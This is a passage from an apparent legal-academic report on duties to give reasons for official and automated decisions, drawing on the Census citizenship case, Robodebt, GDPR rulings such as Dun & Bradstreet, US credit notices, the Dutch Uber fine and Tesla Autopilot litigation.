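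Writing reasons does not counter every bias either. In survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, found that giving reasons did almost nothing to stop people from favouring a policy because their own party had proposed it. Asking them to weigh costs and benefits in numbers helped more, apparently even when they did the sums badly. The participants were ordinary citizens with a simple task, so officials might behave differently.

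### Review and correction

Even if reasons don't improve a decision, they give a court something to check. But Stack's defence of the Chenery rule is much weaker if an agency can state grounds it never acted on.

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in a case about the 2020 census. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the census would ask every household about citizenship for the first time since 1950. Ross said that the Department of Justice had requested the question to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau recommended using existing government records instead. It predicted that the question would reduce response rates among non-citizen households by 5.1 per cent. The government uses the count to allocate seats in Congress and federal money, so places with many immigrants stood to lose both.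 A group of states, cities, counties and non-governmental organisations sued.

The government first gave the trial court papers that fitted Ross's account. It then added a memorandum in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and eventually obtained more than 12,000 further pages of internal documents.

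These records showed that Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Department of Justice's civil rights division became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question. When the Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways of supplying the data, the Department of Justice declined.

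In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five justices held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census was reasonable on the evidence before him. Using records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it also asked the question. Ross was entitled to prefer fewer estimates even though the Bureau thought its own method would be more accurate. His explanation therefore passed the ordinary test from *State Farm*. A different five justices then held that his only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, was the only justice in both majorities.

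Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted that an adequate explanation was sincere. He warned that opponents of any major policy could now allege pretext and draw judges into endless disputes over documents. The majority tried to keep its ruling narrow. It accepted that an official may have political motives as well as the stated reason, and may even arrive in office wanting a particular result, but it found that the stated reason in this case did not appear to explain the decision at all.

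The Supreme Court did not hold the citizenship question itself unlawful, so Ross could have tried again with a different reason. But the deadline for printing the forms had arrived, and in July 2019 the administration gave up. President Trump instead ordered agencies to compile citizenship data from existing records, which was close to what the Bureau had recommended.

The reasons requirement worked here, but it depended on the government disclosing a revealing memorandum during the lawsuit and on the challengers having the money and lawyers to pursue the case. Few people who are refused a benefit or a permit could mount such a challenge. The majority remarked that courts rarely see such an extensive record for this kind of decision, and that they should not see one often.

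The value of review also depends on what agencies do after a remand. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied federal court decisions from the mid-1980s and found that challengers obtained major changes after roughly 40 per cent of remands. William Jordan later studied rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had sent back as arbitrary between 1985 and 1995, and found that agencies still carried out their policies in about 80 per cent of cases. The figures come from different samples and measure different things, since an agency can make a major concession to a challenger and still keep most of its policy. Together they suggest that a remand is worth having, but that many people who win one will get the same result with better reasons, as the managers in the Chenery case did.

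### Respect for the person

People may be owed an explanation even when it would not change the outcome. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving reasons treats people as rational agents who can understand why the state has used its power against them. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power".

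Sarid and Ben-Zvi use the argument to reject two defences of algorithms that nobody can interpret. One is that programmers can explain how they designed the system and what data they trained it on. Sarid and Ben-Zvi ask us to imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and will not say why, but explains who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she guards against bias. All of this may be true and useful, but the applicant still doesn't know why she refused their application.

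The other defence is that human brains are black boxes too. Nobody can trace the biochemistry behind an official's decision, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that biochemistry matters little in law. Officials are asked for the considerations that they took to justify the decision and acted on, which philosophers call motivating reasons. Someone who avoids a cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk has a motivating reason, even though the cake is harmless, and she can state it without knowing anything about her neurons.

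This is a good answer to the point about brains, but it assumes that people can usually report their motivating reasons. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment gave legal reasons that left out something that had apparently influenced them. An official in the same position would give the applicant a respectful but incomplete explanation. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also accept that an uninterpretable algorithm may be accurate or fast enough to justify the loss of reasons, but they claim that the loss is real and that somebody should take it into account.

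In practice, respect suffers most from boilerplate, the standard wording that an organisation sends to everyone. For an office that handles thousands of refusals, boilerplate saves time, treats people consistently and gives a challenger little to attack. A rough test is whether the office could send the same letter to another refused applicant by changing only the name. If it could, the letter describes the office's procedures and leaves out the applicant. A letter telling the applicant in Case A that "our decision was based on our lending criteria" would fail this test, as did SCHUFA's broad outline of its methods.

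### Acceptance

Governments also want people to accept decisions, because people who think a procedure was fair are more likely to comply with the result. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested how giving reasons affects this in an online experiment with 4,250 participants, chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education.

Each participant read about three people waiting for an official decision: an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applying for a master's course. They then saw the authority's letter and rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7. Half saw letters signed by a person, and the other half saw ones stating that the decision was fully automated.

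Each letter also gave one of five kinds of explanation. In the daycare case, the basic letter told the mother that the authority could not offer her child a place. A second version added only that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations". A third gave the general rule, which was to match children to nearby centres according to capacity. The last two versions applied that rule to the mother. One told her that the centres she had chosen had no free places, and the other that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

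Participants rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones with every kind of explanation. Letters about the individual case led to the highest fairness ratings. In the statistical model, a causal explanation raised the rating of a human decision by 0.82 points and of an automated one by 1.22, compared with no explanation. The gap between human and automated decisions was more than 0.47 points with no reasons or only general ones, but about 0.2 with individual reasons. The causal and counterfactual versions raised ratings by about the same amount overall, although the causal one raised them more in the daycare case.

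This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to accept automated decisions, but the sentence about "applicable regulations" also raised fairness ratings, by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for automated ones. It told people nothing, since an authority is always supposed to follow the regulations. When a human made the decision in the university case, it did as well as the individual explanations. An organisation that cares only about limiting complaints may therefore find that boilerplate works fairly well.

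Henning and Langenbach did not vary whether the decisions were correct, so the experiment can't show whether reasons help people tell a right decision from a wrong one. The mother who reads that her chosen centres are full has no way of checking. An explanation that wins acceptance could also undermine review. If the authority made a mistake, a clear and specific letter may make the mother less likely to appeal, and without an appeal nobody will find the mistake.

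People have some ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* (2022) reports experiments in which good reasons for a legal rule made people more inclined to obey it, while questionable reasons could make them less inclined. But readers can only judge whether a reason sounds good, and a false reason can sound excellent, as Ross's reason for the citizenship question did until the documents came out.

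### The cost of explaining

Explaining decisions well takes time, and American lawyers have argued for decades about whether agencies now have to explain too much. Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that strict judicial review had "ossified" rulemaking, because agencies spent years building records to protect their rules from challenge. The standard example is the road safety agency in State Farm. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in a 1990 book that, after losing in court, the agency shifted from making safety rules to ordering recalls of defective cars, which it could justify more easily. Recalls do less for safety than rules if the greater danger lies in cars that work as designed.

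Jason and Susan Yackee replied in 2010 that the problem was more theoretical than real. They examined a large number of federal rules and found little evidence that procedural requirements had seriously slowed agencies down. Chen and Libgober describe the dispute as still lively. Studies of completed rules can't include the rules an agency decided not to attempt.

The burden of explaining individual decisions depends on how many there are and what is at stake. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, accepts that a driver filmed running a red light needs only a short description of what the camera recorded. Somebody applying online for a fishing licence can also wait for an explanation, as long as they can appeal to a person. Pasquale thinks few official decisions are this simple. Decisions about loans or disabled people's care are not, although the offices making them may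 handle just as many.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran from 2015 to 2019, is good evidence that these problems would persist even if officials used only simple systems that anyone could explain. The scheme used no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division.

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government compared the earnings people had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. If the figures didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes several years later. If the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

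Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while claiming. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system treats the student as having hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. It then issues a demand for repayment of money the student was entitled to.

The government could have explained the cause of any of these debts truthfully and completely in two sentences, but that explanation would not have provided a legal justification. The law required the government to establish what somebody earned in a particular fortnight before claiming a debt, and an average does not show that. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

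For years, tribunal review did not stop the government from using averaging to claim debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these unpublished decisions. It dropped or recalculated the individual debts and kept using the method for everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

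In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Explaining the arithmetic to each person would have helped some of them see the mistake, since most people know whether they worked all year. But they would still have needed payslips, and probably a lawyer, to challenge the debt. A duty to state the legal ground for each debt would have been more useful, because the department would have had to put in writing a claim that its own lawyers had doubted.

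### Reasons that no official thought of

In Robodebt, officials at least chose the method, whereas Nevada's employment department has planned to use a language model for the reasoning itself in appeals about unemployment benefits. According to Pasquale, a Google system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply the analysis. A human referee would review this and sign it if they agreed. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

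A referee who agrees with the recommendation only has to sign the document, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The plan therefore makes it easier to approve a wrong recommendation than to correct it, even for a conscientious referee. Factual mistakes are especially worrying because courts reviewing these rulings generally defer to the referee on what happened and which witnesses to believe. If the model misreads a transcript and the referee misses it, the claimant may be unable to correct the error in court.

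The US Department of Transportation's plan to use Gemini would take a similar approach to rules that apply to everyone. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), which discusses a ProPublica investigation, reports that department officials thought the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel said that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. He said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, but wanted "good enough", and that it was "flooding the zone".

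Ascher warns that rules drafted this way may fail in court. But that risk deters careless drafting only as long as models make mistakes that judges can spot.

Officials lose most of the discipline that comes from writing reasons when a model writes them instead. Liu's evidence suggests that leaving the writing to someone else can even make bias worse. Liu studied judges and human writers, so the effect of a language model may differ, but a referee who spends five minutes on a finished draft is unlikely to gain much from deliberating. Reasons can still commit the agency, in Schauer's sense, if it treats the published reasons as binding in later cases. This is less likely if the model writes a new rationale for each case and no official keeps track of the rationales.

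A court can still review the ruling by comparing its text with the evidence, and a claimant can still point out that it misstates what a witness said. But the court can't safely assume that the text explains why the referee signed it. Pasquale notes that Australian courts have sometimes required a minister to consider the material personally. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about building on land that First Nations women considered sacred, the law required a minister to consider representations, and he relied on a summary of them. The court held that this was not enough, because he had considered someone else's view of the representations. American courts emphasize the explanation instead.

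Respect depends on whether an official actually adopts the reasons. A referee who checks a model's draft, agrees with it and is prepared to defend it to the claimant has motivating reasons, but one who signs without reading has none to give. Acceptance doesn't depend on whether the official adopts the reasons, since the people in Henning and Langenbach's experiment responded to the letter in front of them. A language model can write an individual letter for every claimant at almost no cost, which would remove the usual excuse for boilerplate. But an agency could then gain the goodwill that comes with individual reasons without having reasoned about each case.

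### From decisions to accidents

These four purposes apply less well to accidents. In Case B there is probably no decision to justify, and the firm's customers need to know the cause.

Some of the discipline can carry over if the duty exists before the accident. A firm that expects to answer to an investigator whose views it can't predict has a reason to limit what its agent can delete and to keep the transcript. Expecting to answer, and not knowing the investigator's views, are roughly Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability, although the experiments tested individual judgement and not how companies set up software. Review also carries over, but its aim changes from correcting a decision to finding and fixing a fault. The customers are owed the same respect as an applicant refused a benefit, and a general description of how AI agents work would help them no more than the official's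 account of her own appointment would help the applicant.

The Chenery rule against late explanations does not suit accidents, because almost everything worth knowing emerges only after somebody has examined the logs and tried to reproduce the failure. An explanation given within hours may well be wrong. A late explanation can still be a pretext, though, since the firm, the agent's maker and the model's provider would each prefer to blame one of the others.

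Getting customers to accept an explanation is probably the worst aim to have after an accident. If a plausible explanation satisfies them too soon, the investigation may stop before anyone finds the setting that will delete another firm's records.

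## Statutory rights to an explanation of an automated decision

Private lenders generally have no common-law duty to give reasons, so the applicant in Case A has to rely on a statute. The explanation the applicant can demand depends on where they live and, in some places, on whether any of the lender's staff took part in the refusal.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers most uses of personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

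Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to supply the same information without waiting for a request.

The GDPR refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties on their own.

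In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed, pointing out that legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also noted that Article 15 requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, which apply before anyone has made a decision. Since nobody can explain a decision before it is made, they read this wording as requiring only a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision.

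On the narrower reading, the applicant in Case A would get a letter about how the lender's scoring works in general, with nothing about the score of 20.

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 also let a company argue that it had not made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU limited this argument by treating a credit score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that ruling otherwise would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22". Without this ruling, a credit agency could have avoided the prohibition by leaving the last step to the bank, even if the bank followed the score mechanically.

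Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies, and it must explain them on request. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a German administrative court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA must explain how it had calculated individuals' scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court sided with a regulator that had issued an order against a solar company over automatic credit checks on customers before home visits.

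Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score depends on how it treats applicants generally, which a single applicant can't see. The German court in the SCHUFA case had found a general pattern of refusals, but someone who was turned down once would struggle to prove such a pattern.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU settled most of the dispute about explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy.

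CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court held that she could not work out from this how the company had reached her score.

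That ruling became final, but D&B sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, but the city refused, saying D&B had already done enough. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert said this included the data about her that D&B had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

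D&B had given CK information, including a score, showing that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false, because the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. It therefore asked the CJEU whether people must receive enough information to check whether an explanation is accurate, since otherwise a company could send them a false one.

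In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the decision-making mechanism and its result. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Even if the system is complicated, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

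The CJEU also held that sending someone the algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, is not enough, because neither is the concise and intelligible explanation the GDPR requires. Under this ruling, more disclosure does not always make a better explanation. For example, a formula with 200 terms might let an expert reproduce CK's score without helping CK understand it.

For credit scores, the CJEU suggested that national courts could find it sufficient for the company to state how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation suits someone who wants to know what to fix. The CJEU offered it only as a possibility, so a national court can still require more.

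The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In the Houston case, by contrast, the judge let SAS keep its secrets but would have barred the school district from using the scores.

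The CJEU was less clear about how to check whether an explanation is true. The words "actually applied" mean that a false explanation breaches the GDPR, and D&B had to explain why the score it had reported to CK differed from the one behind the refusal. But the CJEU merged the Vienna court's question about checking accuracy into a broader one about content, and did not adopt the expert's list. It said people can check their own personal data under another part of Article 15, which would help CK find a wrong address on her file but not a wrong calculation. A regulator or judge who receives the secret material can compare it with the company's letter, but the customer usually has to trust the letter.

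The remedy can also be weak. More than five years after CK won a final ruling, the courts were still deciding what D&B had to tell her about a €10 phone contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the people affected believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system.

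Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those that manage critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used to score people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants, assess entitlement to public benefits and help decide asylum claims. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A loan officer who reads the score, thinks about it and refuses the loan has still based the decision on the system's output. But the Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, which excludes programs that simply carry out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt, with its division by 26, would probably fall outside Article 86. The GDPR would cover it if no human was meaningfully involved.

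Article 86 will probably have little practical effect until December 2027. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted that July, postponed three sections of the Act on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Article 86 is not in those sections, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the postponed sections.

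The amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep its present scoring model and owe nobody an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Borrowers in the EU have a better option under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026 and which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. If a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, and for a human review. This right, too, applies even if a member of staff takes part in the decision.

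### American credit notices

The American duty is much older. Congress added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly because lenders who had to state their reasons would find it harder to discriminate. It applies to any refusal of credit, whether a computer, a committee or a bank manager made it. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It can give its reasons then or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

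Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requires a faithful explanation more clearly than anything in the text of the GDPR does. An applicant can sue for actual damages, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

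The commentary also describes ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring model. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the model in Case A uses three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 2 | 20 | −18 |
| Existing debts | 6 | 9 | −3 |
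| Income | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| Total | 20 | 35 | −15 |

The payment record, with its unpaid phone bill, ranks first and the debts rank second, and the lender could list both. But if the applicant reduced their debts to the average, they would score 23 and still be refused. A "principal reason" is therefore a factor on which the applicant did relatively badly, and changing it may not change the outcome. The notice doesn't have to distinguish factors that would change the outcome from those that wouldn't. The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough for someone who moved house too recently.

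The method is also harder to apply to a neural network, which may not give each factor its own points. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, said that a lender may not use an algorithm for credit decisions if the algorithm is too opaque for the lender to identify specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

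These circulars gave the bureau's interpretation and did not bind the courts. The bureau has since turned against this kind of guidance, withdrawing 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. But lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons because Regulation B and its commentary require it, and applicants can sue regardless of the bureau's enforcement policy.

### Britain, China and two American states

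The UK inherited the GDPR and then loosened its limits on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in changes that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must give people information about the decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. The UK also kept the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

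The Act doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but don't have to follow it. From March to May 2026, the UK regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance about the new rules.

In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The word "solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so the right to an explanation may extend to decisions in which a human took part. The article doesn't specify what the explanation must contain. If a company rejects a person's request, they can sue, and if the handling of their data harmed them, the company has to prove that it was not at fault.

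Minnesota has one of the most specific rules among American states. Since July 2025, its privacy law has let people question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision about them. They can learn the reason for the result and, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different one and could do in future. If the decision relied on inaccurate data, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, and it exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers, so it would probably not help the applicant in Case A. California adopted rules in 2025 that give people access to the logic behind significant automated decisions. Businesses must comply from January 2027, but the rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

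### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the largest GDPR penalty so far for automated decisions. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, accounts were deactivated temporarily for suspected fraud and permanently for persistently low customer ratings. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found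 a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits and had told drivers less about automated decision-making than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped both practices. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. A spokesperson told Reuters (*Netherlands*, 2026) that the company strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions.

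The fine establishes less about explanation than its size suggests. The official summary cites Articles 13 and 22 but not Article 15, under which CK had won her right to an explanation. Article 13 covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain. Newman (2026) goes further in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, reporting that Uber gave drivers too little information about the reasons for the deactivations to understand and challenge them. Even on that account, the authority objected to how little Uber had told drivers and did not set a test for whether a stated reason is true. The published summary also gives no separate amount for the failure to inform.

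Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. That could have prevented some mistaken deactivations, but it could also have taken the decisions outside Article 22, and the people affected would then have lost their clearest right to an explanation.

An earlier case addressed Uber's duties to individual drivers more directly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain several automated deactivations, including the main factors and how they affected the decision. Uber had argued that its staff were involved, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

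A newer EU law on platform work entitles workers to an explanation of decisions that an automated system takes or merely supports. It also entitles them to written reasons by the time a platform suspends or closes their account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the law into national law.

### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the lender in Case A refuses the loan by computer, using the three factors in the table and a payment record from a credit bureau. In the United States, a letter like this would probably comply if it also included a standard notice about discrimination:

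> We cannot offer you the loan you applied for. Our principal reasons were delinquent credit obligations with others and excessive obligations in relation to your income. We used a report from Northern Credit Bureau. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it to you. You have 60 days to request a free copy of your report, and you can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

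Credit reporting law may also require the lender to state the score. The applicant gets this letter without having to ask, but it doesn't mention the phone bill. They would have to order the report and recognise the bill as the problem to discover that it belongs to a stranger with the same name. They might instead spend months paying off debts that didn't affect the decision.

In the EU, the applicant might have to write to the lender first. A reply that followed *Dun & Bradstreet* could read:

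> A computer program refused your application, and no member of our staff took part. It used your income, your existing debts and a payment record from Northern Credit Bureau. You scored 20, and we lend to people who score 35 or more. The payment record shows an unpaid phone bill, which lowered your score by 18 points. Without it, you would have scored 38 and we would have offered you the loan. You can tell us if anything is wrong, challenge the result, and ask a member of staff to review the decision.

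This letter is much more useful to someone who wants to correct a mistake, because it identifies the data and a factor that would have changed the result. The lender might not have to include every number, since the CJEU left the form of the explanation to national courts.

Neither letter justifies giving an unpaid phone bill so much weight. An English or American court reviewing a public agency would expect the agency to explain how its facts led to its conclusion, whereas the letters need only state the facts.

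### What the statutes leave out

If the lender in Case A has an employee approve each refusal, the American letter stays the same, but the GDPR may no longer apply. Regulators have tried to stop companies from using a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority consulted in 2025 on the position that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when appropriate. This is difficult to check from outside, because an employee who agrees with the system 99 per cent of the time may be approving its decisions without scrutiny or supervising a good model. The newer EU rules on credit and platform work avoid the problem by covering decisions that a system only supports, but they apply only to those industries.

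The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

A second group of people get nothing from these rights because nobody made a decision about them. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, for example, has not applied for anything. In Case B, the agent deleted records about the firm's customers, but it did not assess any customer or refuse them a service. The GDPR treats an accidental loss of personal data as a breach, so the firm may have to report it to the regulator within 72 hours and, if the risk to customers is high, tell them what happened, the likely consequences and what it is doing in response. The notice to customers need not explain why the agent ran the command. The AI Act will require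 providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and report them to authorities, but not to the people harmed.

The third weakness, which the Vienna court noticed, is that neither American nor European law specifies how to test whether a particular letter complies. American law expressly requires accurate reasons, and European law requires an account of what the company "actually applied". A regulator could recalculate the score from an ordinary points model, but for a neural network the lender will usually rely on a method that approximates the model. No statute sets an acceptable margin of error for that approximation or requires the lender to report one.

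Testing also depends on records. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with the information used to evaluate them and the stated reasons for the decision, but it doesn't expressly require them to keep a working copy of the model. A regulator may therefore have the information and the stated reasons but no way to find out whether the information led to those reasons.

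Most letters will never be tested, because in the EU the person generally has to ask, and many don't know that they can. A survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. The authority published draft guidance on explanations the same month, but better explanations won't help people who never ask for one. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) describes the draft as requiring organisations to provide two forms of explanation.

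## What a court can demand when an injured person sues

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no right to an explanation under credit or data protection law, but can sue for damages. The court will seldom order anyone to explain the accident, because it only has to decide whether the defendant must pay. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the harm, and how large the losses were. In a product defect claim, they must prove a defect instead of carelessness.

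In England and the United States, claimants must show that each of these things is more likely true than not. If the court cannot choose between two accounts on the evidence, the party with the burden of proof, usually the claimant, loses. So if nobody can say why the car failed to brake, the manufacturer normally benefits, even though it built the software. As Mondaq notes, manufacturers typically know far more about how their products work than the people those products injure.

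### Getting hold of the evidence

In an American federal lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, within limits of cost and relevance. The rule on questioning companies comes closest to an explanation duty. The claimant lists topics, and the company has to send a witness who can report what the company knows or could reasonably find out about them. The pedestrian's lawyer could list "why the car did not brake" as a topic. The manufacturer would then have to search its logs and ask its engineers, but it probably would not have to start a research project on a neural network that none of them understands.

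Under the federal rules, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep its electronic records. If it fails and nobody can replace them, the judge can take measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The party must have meant to deprive its opponent of the records before the judge can tell jurors to assume they were unfavourable or decide the case for the opponent. A company that routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days, before anyone has complained, would normally face no penalty.

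Judges can also penalise a party that refuses to produce records it has, though they rarely go as far as ending the case. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family whose 19-year-old daughter died in a crash asked a Florida court for a case-ending penalty, claiming that Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

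On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

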